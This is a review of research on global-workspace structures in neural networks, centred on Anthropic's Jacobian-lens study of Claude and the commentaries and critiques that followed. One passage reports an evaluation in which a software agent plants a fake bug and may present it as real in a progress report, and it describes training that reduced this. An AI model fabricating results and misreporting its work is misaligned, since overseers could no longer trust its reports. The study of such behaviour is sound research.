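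A shared workspace reduces the amount of computation when there are many positions. One task used images cut into 256 patches. Comparing every patch with every other takes 65,536 comparisons, while writing from 256 patches to 8 slots and reading back takes about 4,096. Doubling the number of patches quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

The effect on accuracy varied a lot. The workspace model learned faster than the ordinary transformer and reached a higher accuracy both when deciding whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle and when answering questions about coloured shapes. On CATER, a set of videos in which the network must locate an object that other objects may cover, the best workspace model scored 71.3% and the ordinary transformer 70.8%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Goyal and colleagues also tested a network of ten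 modules that learned one Atari game and then another. Replacing the direct links between the modules with a workspace raised the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

Two control experiments on the coloured shapes support the explanation. A transformer with a second round of ordinary attention in each layer did not perform as well as one with the workspace, so the gain did not come from extra processing alone. Erasing the workspace at every layer made learning much slower, which suggests that part of the benefit came from carrying information forward in the slots.

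The clearest evidence on capacity comes from a task in which a network predicts the movement of bouncing balls. The table shows the network's prediction error and how well it kept the balls separate in its internal representation, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
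| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the decline at 10 slots as support for limited capacity. It does support that idea, but only on one task. The same results also show that a workspace of the wrong size can be useless or harmful, since the network did worse with 2 slots than with no workspace.

None of these comparisons tests whether a workspace is required. The ordinary transformer located the hidden object almost as often as its rival, so a model can do that task without a workspace. Even a large gap would show only that one alternative did worse after a certain amount of training. Most large language models still use pairwise attention, although engineers continue to look for more efficient substitutes. In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) present a workspace-style replacement whose time and memory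 use grow in proportion to the length of the input. It can reuse the weights of an existing transformer, and they report that it matches or exceeds their baselines on language, vision and speech.

### Chaining one skill many times

Workspace theory associates the workspace with tasks that combine several operations in sequence. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small network for one such task, adding two numbers and giving the last digit of the sum. The network has an input module, a module that adds one, and an output module, all connected through a workspace. At each step, a controller sets how far the gate to each module opens. To add 3 to 2, the controller should let the input module write 2 into the workspace, call the add-one module three times, and then send the 5 to the output module.

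In the simplest version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed the modules by hand and trained only the controller, which learned the right sequence for every combination of digits. In a harder version, the network read handwritten digits and learned its modules from data. It was right 90% of the time, though the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates while the add-one module was learning.

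They then left some numbers out of training, so a network might learn to add anything from 1 to 7 and then have to add 9. They compared the hand-designed version with a transformer and with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step. The workspace network had fewer parameters and did significantly better in every condition except the one where networks trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8. The other two networks seemed to go straight to a memorised answer, since their internal states changed little from step to step. The workspace network took longer to add larger numbers, as a system that counts would.

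The experiment does not show how much of this the workspace contributed. The network started with a perfect add-one module, which provided most of the knowledge needed for addition, while the LSTM and the transformer had to learn everything from examples. A fairer comparison would give all three networks the same module, or connect the same modules without a workspace. Counting is also slower than recalling a memorised sum. Adding 9 takes 11 steps (one to read the input, nine to count and one to answer), while a network that has memorised the sum can answer immediately.

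### Adding a workspace to a language model

Both of those projects trained small networks from scratch. In 2026 Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues added what they call a Global Key-Value Workspace to language models that were already trained. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a key-value cache, which holds what its attention heads need to retrieve from earlier tokens. According to Huang and Wang, the new method selects components of this cache, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all the components. Reasoning improved, and selecting fewer components kept much of the benefit of broadcasting everything while taking less computation.

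Huang and Wang's summary is weak evidence that the method works well, because they name no tasks and don't say how large the gain was, and because a Jun Wang is an author of both works. The summary does suggest that the benefit came mainly from sharing information widely. If a smaller selection keeps much but not all of the benefit, then limiting capacity saved computation but lowered performance somewhat, unlike in the bouncing-ball experiment.

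An earlier project by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion, though they did not describe it as a workspace. In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer an extra module that rewrites the whole cache after every 16 tokens. They trained very small models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Ordinary transformers with 4 million and 16 million parameters both got 80% of the test problems right, while the 4-million model with a module of 0.7 million parameters got 97%. With a larger module, it also solved 19% of problems with nine- or ten-digit numbers, while no ordinary model solved more than about 6%. The module made almost no difference on Sudoku.

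The rewritten cache was as large as the original, and shrinking it reduced accuracy. When Oomerjee and colleagues made the module discard all but 256 tokens, accuracy on multiplication fell from 97% to 84%. With only 128 tokens, it fell to 46%.

Oomerjee and colleagues go further and call periodic rewriting of the cache necessary for improving how transformers generalise in reasoning. Their proof does not establish this. It starts from the idea that a network generalises best if its internal state keeps what helps to predict the future and discards the rest of the input. They prove that ordinary training raises a lower bound on a sum of several quantities, one of which is how much the cache retains about the input. But the bound can rise without the cache retaining more. Even if the cache retained everything, later layers might ignore the irrelevant parts.

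### Whether a trained network uses its workspace

Engineers can give a network a workspace, but training determines what the network does with it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied this in a language model with 6.9 million parameters whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads facts about who holds which object, and another about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two.

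The model answered 98% of such questions correctly. When He and Wu switched the workspace off, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, but it barely changed on questions that needed only one module. This doesn't show which module combines the facts. The first module might send the name of the person who has the football, and the second might then look up where that person is. In a model where the first module can see all the facts, it might instead work out the location itself and send that.

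He and Wu distinguished these cases by moving a message from one input to another. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When the first module's message from the second input is transplanted into the first, a model that ignores the message should output "room", and one that passes on a finished answer should output "kitchen". Only a model that takes the name "Bill" from the message and looks it up among the original facts should output "hospital". The output matched this last prediction in 97% of cases.

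For this model, He and Wu could prove that communication is required. With the channel off, the answering module has only the question and its own facts, and its best possible guess would be right about half the time (46% to 53%). Doing better requires a message from the other module. That message does not have to pass through a global workspace, because He and Wu found the same pattern of combining in models whose modules send messages directly to each other, and in models that give every module a fixed, equal share of the channel, with no competition to enter it.

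The trained models also depended on the workspace more than they had to. With it switched off, they answered correctly only 21% to 27% of the time, well below the accuracy their remaining information allowed. In another set of models, the answering module had access to both kinds of fact and could have answered alone, but it still came to rely on the workspace. Switching the workspace off lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. That ablation alone would make the workspace look essential, even though the module could have learned to answer without it.

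Training can also leave a built-in workspace almost unused. He and Wu built a similar model in which a single module reads all the facts and the output can also read the workspace directly. It learned to answer every test question, half of which required combining two facts. When they switched off everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, because the one module had learned to do both look-ups itself. Building in a workspace therefore cannot show whether training would produce one unaided. Evidence on that has to come from networks such as Claude, in which Anthropic reported a workspace that nobody had designed.

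## A workspace-like structure found in a deployed language model

Claude's designers gave it no workspace beyond the residual stream that every transformer has. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines whether training produced one. People can usually put into words whatever they are conscious of, so the researchers searched for representations that could influence the model's words, either immediately or later. They then tested whether these representations also behave as the contents of a workspace should, by responding to instructions, carrying the intermediate steps of reasoning, serving many different tasks, and playing little part in routine processing.

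Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The researchers number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

### How the Jacobian lens works

An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the table that normally turns the final stream into token scores. This treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. It works well near the end of a model, but earlier layers represent the same concepts in different directions, so its output at those layers is often gibberish.

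The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, allows for the remaining layers. Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers and alters the numbers in the final stream, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, one for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged many such tables:

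J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 128-token passages from text similar to the model's training data.

Averaging over many passages separates a concept from how any one passage uses it. Suppose that in a question about legs, strengthening the "spider" pattern raises the score of "spider" by 1 and "eight" by 3. In a passage about phobias, it raises "spider" by 1 and "fear" by 3. Across a thousand passages, the effects on "eight" and "fear" almost disappear from the average because few passages involve them, while the effect on "spider" stays close to 1. The average therefore reflects the model's general disposition to say "spider".

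To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ for one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, for small changes and on average over contexts, this direction raises that token's score fastest.

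The article *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3, a small 34-layer open model from Google. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" replaced it.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that an average of slopes can sensibly read a whole activation, even though each slope describes only the effect of a small change. One linear formula can be used to predict the average final stream, at present and later positions, from the stream at layer ℓ. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the table of slopes that gives this formula the smallest squared error. Real activations are not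 Gaussian, and the later layers are not linear. The errors from both mismatches grow with distance from the final layer, which would explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with two other lenses, including the tuned lens, which fits a formula at each layer to predict the model's actual output. The tuned lens predicted the next token best and the J-lens worst. But on six sets of prompts that each required a known, unstated concept, the J-lens was best at finding that concept, while the tuned lens tended to find the final answer instead. On multi-hop questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses.

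The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Photosynthesis", for example, appears only as the fragment "phot". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limitation, and Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions of their own. Some failures in their experiments may come from concepts with no single-token name.

### The J-space and the swap

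A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its stream has numbers, so combining enough J-lens vectors can produce any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. In the same way, three evenly spaced arrows from the centre of a page can reach any point on it when mixed two at a time, but only the points along three lines when used one at a time.

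An algorithm finds a point in the J-space close to a given activation. That point is the activation's J-space part, and subtracting it from the activation gives the remainder.

To replace one concept with another, the researchers measure how much of each is in the activation and exchange the two amounts. If V is a table holding the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which separates the amounts even when the two vectors partly overlap. The new activation is

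h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If the stream holds 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it holds 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

### Reports and instructions

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

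The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so some connection with the model's words is inevitable. A fairer test is whether other representations of the same concept work equally well. The researchers recorded the stream after prompts such as "Tell me about rugby", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, roughly its share of the vector's squared length.

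The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. (Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves did so in 88%.) When the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the effect of the remainders fell to zero, so even that small effect had passed through the J-space.

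In a second test, the researchers told the model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the stream at the user's question, the model reported lightning. It did not use the word earlier in its response, so the vector did more than make the model say it at every opportunity. Across 100 concepts, the model named the inserted one in most trials.

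People can also hold something in mind while doing something else. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the J-lens readout at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" over successive layers. In both cases the model wrote only the sentence it was copying.

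These results are weaker than they look, because mentioning a concept was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only modestly to this effect. In a more informative experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. Across four experiments of this kind, genuine examples, such as Python code, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. The instruction therefore changed the J-space while leaving the model's other representation of the code almost unchanged.

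### Carrying the intermediate steps of reasoning

The J-lens was built to find things a model might say, but it also finds concepts the model uses to reach an answer and never says. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers, and swapping that concept for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

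On 50 multi-hop questions like this one, the swap made the predicted new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animal ("spider" for "ant") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained some of "8" and the "ant" vector some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

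As with reports, the researchers tested whether the J-space part of the representation mattered more than the rest. For each of 90 multi-hop questions, they made a probe for the intermediate concept by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. The J-space part of a probe typically explained 10–15% of its variance. Swapping these parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors directly. Swapping the remainders worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts for the intermediate concept fixed. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to reconstruct the concept in the J-space.

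As Opus 4.5 processed the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the J-lens readout in that order. The researchers then replaced intermediate results with 63 in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. If the swap had merely pushed a number towards the output, the model would have favoured 63 both times.

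Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and placed only the result there.

The same kind of swap works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." "Fight" was already in the J-lens readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light," the line ended in "morning light," so the word before the rhyme changed too.

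### One representation for several questions

To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues applied a single swap, "China" in place of "France", to prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question, one swap should not have changed all three answers.

The full experiment gave less consistent results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. *J-Space* treats the result as meaningful evidence of reuse, but not of perfect control over the answer.

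The average combines very different results for different kinds of concept. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "three" may not match the J-lens vector for the word. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it supports broadcast for countries but not for every kind of concept.

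### What the model does without the J-space

In workspace theory, well-practised processes can run without using the workspace. The researchers looked for this in tasks that use the same fact in different ways. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" within the accompanying question. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The pattern held across eight passages.

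The swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could still have identified the language from it. But that was also true when the model named Victor Hugo. For some reason, it used the altered representation for one task and not the other.

Another experiment used text with lines of a consistent width. Models can learn to continue such text, which requires some information about how many characters a line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties throughout the text did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had information about line length in all three cases but used the J-space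 only when answering the two questions.

The researchers then removed the J-space more generally. At every position, across a range of layers, they deleted the stream's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to produce next, so that the ablation would not simply stop it from saying its answer. At the heaviest setting, which covered the most layers, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

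The table shows how ablation affected 12 of the 14 tasks in a wider set of tests.

| Result for Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost unaffected, even by the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop reasoning, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

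The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, but the model wrote out its working before answering in one and answered directly in the other. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

The results do not divide neatly into reasoning and routine tasks. The tasks on which performance was preserved all involve choosing between options or copying from a passage, while those on which it collapsed all involve producing new text. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, but performance on trivia questions collapsed. The J-space may therefore matter for producing an answer without options to choose from, as well as for reasoning. However, producing text is probably not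 the only factor, because performance held up relatively well on mathematics problems with written working, which require a lot of new text.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that do not need it. But that definition would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true whatever the experiments found. Testing the claim would require classifying tasks as automatic before running the ablation.

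In another ablation, the researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. Deleting the "France" vector in the early part of the J-space's working range barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, the model wrongly said France about five times as often as it did without the deletion. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the word more than produce it.

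In the second, the researchers asked the model to describe its own experience. Ablating the J-space left its descriptions fluent but made them flat and mechanical, while most other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Descriptions of another person's experience became flat in the same way, so the J-space seems to support language about experience in general, not just self-description.

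### Changing the J-space through training

If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things should change its reasoning, even when it says none of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks, added a request to stop and reflect, and trained the model to respond with reflections based on Anthropic's ethical principles. They did not train it on how to carry out the tasks.

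They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In each of 27 test cases, the model had to write a progress report as a software agent that had failed to find a bug and had planted a fake one. On a scale from 0 (openly admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active in the J-space. Deleting 176 vectors for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the score of the model without this training at 0.25.

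On a second test, which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, the same kind of deletion reversed only part of the improvement, so training had evidently changed other things as well.

### Where the J-space operates and how much it holds

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about layer 38 and layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to produce. The researchers call the middle range the workspace. But they located it using J-lens readouts, so the workspace may begin earlier than the J-lens can detect.

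A test with ambiguous inputs avoids this problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. They then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two countries alone. In early layers, the position roughly followed the blend, so an input that was 30% China and 70% France produced an activation about 30% of the way from France to China. From around layer 38, the activation lay close to one country or the other, and a small change in the blend could switch it from one to the other.

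When the blend was evenly balanced, the J-space activation for individual sentences still tended to settle on one of the two countries. This resembles ignition, the sudden jump in activity that global neuronal workspace theory predicts when a stimulus enters awareness. But activation outside the J-space also shifted towards one country, slightly later and less sharply. The change is therefore a general feature of the middle layers and may not mark entry into a workspace.

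The researchers estimated capacity by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of the stream until another vector improved it less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 vectors, which together explained less than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

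The 25 vectors also do not each represent a separate idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the J-space at once, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space after it had read only the first few. The J-space seemed to represent the category "animals" through many related vectors. When the list changed to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single word.

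Some contents also tend to exclude others. When told to concentrate on two concepts at once, the model could hold both at the same token. But when it had to hold a concept and solve an arithmetic problem, the two appeared together less often. At tokens where one was present, the other appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control condition.

### Broadcast through the model's components

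The researchers then examined how strongly the model's components respond to J-lens vectors by passing single directions through the next MLP and measuring the size of the output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced an output roughly ten times as large as random directions did. The directions in which individual MLP neurons write their results produced an output about as large as random directions did.

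One would expect this pattern from a broadcast format. But some extra amplification would probably appear even in a network without a workspace, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the final layer.

An ablation strengthens the evidence from attention heads. The researchers looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one faithfully to other positions, then switched off the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers. The model then reported inserted thoughts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's first choice of next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These broadcast heads therefore seem to specialize in moving J-space content between positions.

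The researchers did not establish two of workspace theory's four conditions. They did not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate specialist modules, and they do not know what determines which concepts enter the J-space. Broadcast also works differently from how it is thought to work in the brain. Within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a component in layer 20 cannot receive what the model writes to the J-space at layer 60 until the model has produced another token.

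### From Claude to learning systems in general

Gurnee and colleagues extend their conclusion well beyond Claude, writing that their discovery suggests that the functional architecture associated with conscious access is "a solution that learning systems converge on when faced with the right computational pressures". Anthropic's summary is broader still, describing a mental workspace as apparently a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at for certain kinds of problems.

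The table places the findings on the ladder of claims, which runs from present through used and convergent to required.

| Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Unstated concepts appear in J-lens readouts, including when instructions ask for them | Present |
| Swaps change reports, multi-hop answers and facts about countries | Used |
| Swapping Spanish for French changes answers but not continuation | Used for some tasks and not others |
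| Ablation ruins some tasks and spares others | Used |
| Deleting ethics-related vectors undoes much of the reflection training | Used |
| The J-space has a middle band and a limited capacity | Present |
| MLPs amplify J-lens vectors about tenfold | Present |
| Switching off broadcast heads reduces reports of inserted thoughts | Used |
| Activations settle on one reading of an ambiguous input | Present |

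None of these findings establishes convergence. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gave similar results on several tests, but they come from one company and probably share much of their design and training data. The J-space is also present in a base model, so assistant training cannot be its only source, but the base model is not an independent case. Evidence from other developers' models is mixed so far. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model and accepts the main claims in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on two small, older models. The human brain would be a very different example, but researchers still dispute whether it has a global workspace.

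The ablations come closest to suggesting that the J-space is required, since multi-hop reasoning almost disappears without it. But they removed the J-space from a network that had already learned to depend on it. He and Wu's small models also failed badly when the researchers switched off a built-in workspace, even though some of them had enough information to answer without it. To show that an ability requires a J-space, researchers would have to prevent one from forming during training and find that the ability never develops.

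The paper's explanation for the J-space is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it may be efficient for it to store intermediate results in a form close to words. If that is right, the contents of a workspace should depend on what a system can produce. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. The J-lens would probably miss it because all its directions correspond to text tokens, so testing the prediction would require a lens built around images.

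## Does the finding show a workspace? Commentary, replication and rival explanations

Anthropic published its paper alongside three commentaries that it had invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose neuronal version of workspace theory inspired much of the work, wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, wrote another. Neel Nanda wrote the third after repeating some of the experiments on another developer's model. All of them accept that Anthropic found something important inside Claude, but they differ over how much of a workspace it is. (The first two commentaries also discuss subjective experience, about which Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.)

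### The case for a universal solution

Dehaene and Naccache stress that nobody designed the J-space. Claude's architecture doesn't separate specialist modules from a workspace, and its training doesn't explicitly encourage such a separation. They infer that the separation appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. Brains and Claude both have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing, so evolution and training may have converged on the same solution.

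They also describe a new test, modelled on trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. If the two stimuli overlap in time, this learning can happen without awareness. If a second or two separates them, it seems to require awareness, presumably because something has to keep the first stimulus active during the gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. A sequence that begins with "violin", for example, always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word after a long gap, but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the theory, but a long gap probably makes the task harder, and any damage usually reduces performance more on harder tasks. The test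 therefore also needs a control that removes unrelated patterns of the same size.

Dehaene and Naccache list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Anthropic's experiments with blended words partly show the all-or-none entry that their theory predicts. But those experiments test which of two contents enters, while the theory also covers whether a weak content enters at all. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model the same picture at many levels of contrast. Activity in the early layers should rise smoothly with contrast, while J-space activity should switch on abruptly. Near the threshold, the same picture should enter on some runs but not others. In the brain, changing background activity causes this variation, but a language model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same input, so researchers would have to add the variation themselves.

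The J-space also seems to hold about 25 J-lens vectors at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates the number, since several words may describe one object or scene. Anthropic's tests with lists of unrelated words support this suspicion.

The mechanisms differ more clearly. In the neuronal theory, dedicated cells form the workspace, but the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. A brain's workspace also sustains its own activity through loops between regions, while a transformer only passes information forward in response to input. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that two features partly substitute for these loops. Successive layers can act like successive moments, and each word the model writes becomes new input. They think the brain's physical limits favoured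 dedicated cells, and that such details matter little to whether a machine can do the same job.

That reply helps their case for a workspace but narrows the claim about convergence. If brains and language models do the same job with different mechanisms, researchers could infer from a future system's abilities what job to look for, but not what mechanism performs it. The two cases are also not fully independent. Claude learned from text that people wrote, and learning to imitate human reasoning might have given it a humanlike way of organising intermediate results. Butlin and colleagues also mention the possibility that the accessible representations are merely a by-product of other useful abilities.

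### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the phrase "global workspace" can cover:

- Privileged set: the model can report, manipulate and reason with certain representations, and not with most others.
- Privileged stream: these representations form a unified whole, for instance because they share the mechanisms that control what gets in and how it affects the rest of the model.
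- Workspace in the theory's sense: the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

A model could have a privileged set of representations without a stream. Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing. The two groups hardly influence each other and affect reasoning in different ways. Every swap experiment might work in such a model, even though it has no single mechanism that could be called a workspace.

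They consider the privileged set well supported but see only suggestive evidence for the stream. A limited number of J-lens vectors are active at once, which suggests that the contents compete for a common resource. Earlier contents influence later ones, as when 21 leads to 42 in a calculation. Some attention heads preferentially carry J-space contents between positions, but the scores for those heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Nobody yet knows how contents enter the J-space, which matters because in a stream the current contents should influence what enters next.

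Another weakness in the evidence on capacity is that counting J-lens vectors could overestimate or underestimate the number of concepts in a workspace. Butlin and colleagues call whatever real workspace the model might have the "W-space", and they expect the J-space to be a distorted picture of it. The J-lens has separate vectors for "Dog", " dog" and "chien", which might all correspond to one concept, and none for concepts that take several tokens.

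A workspace in the theory's full sense broadcasts to separate modules, and Anthropic acknowledges that it found no evidence of these. A transformer may instead contain many partly entangled circuits that differ in sophistication, which would make it unclear what broadcasting to every module means. Butlin and colleagues still don't object to the name "global workspace", partly because the picture of modules around a central channel may be an idealisation in people too.

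### How much of the influence comes from the method

Butlin and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Anthropic found that J-lens vectors are unusually influential, but this may be partly because the J-lens selects directions for their influence on the output. Similarly, a survey of a company's most-quoted employees would find them influential whether or not they worked as a team.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what the method favours. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream along some direction and records how the final stream changes, at many later positions and in many contexts. The strength of that direction in the J-lens is exactly

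average size of the change × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

where each consistency lies between 0 and 1. If a nudge along direction A always changes the final stream by 2 units in the same way, A's strength is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. If a nudge along direction B produces changes of 10 units that point in opposite ways in different contexts and cancel out, B's strength is 10 × 1 × 0 = 0. The lens would miss B, although B has five times the effect in any one context. In four open models, the directions that the lens favoured were more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts.

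Some of the J-space's workspace-like traits follow from this formula. Its contents tend to persist from one word to the next, as expected when the lens favours directions whose effects persist. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the lens can explain any share of the variance in the stream, so the J-space's low share, less than a tenth, is not by itself a sign of a small, selective channel like a workspace. They also found that the lens responded to the same kind of consistency in a Bayes filter, a standard procedure for updating probabilities about hidden states, although a Bayes filter has no competition for entry to a shared channel. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace.

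Anthropic's controls address only part of this objection. The main control compared the J-space part of a concept's representation with the remainder, scaled to the same size, so the size of the intervention can't explain the result. But the J-lens selects directions that affect words, which gave the J-space part an advantage in any test that measured changes in words.

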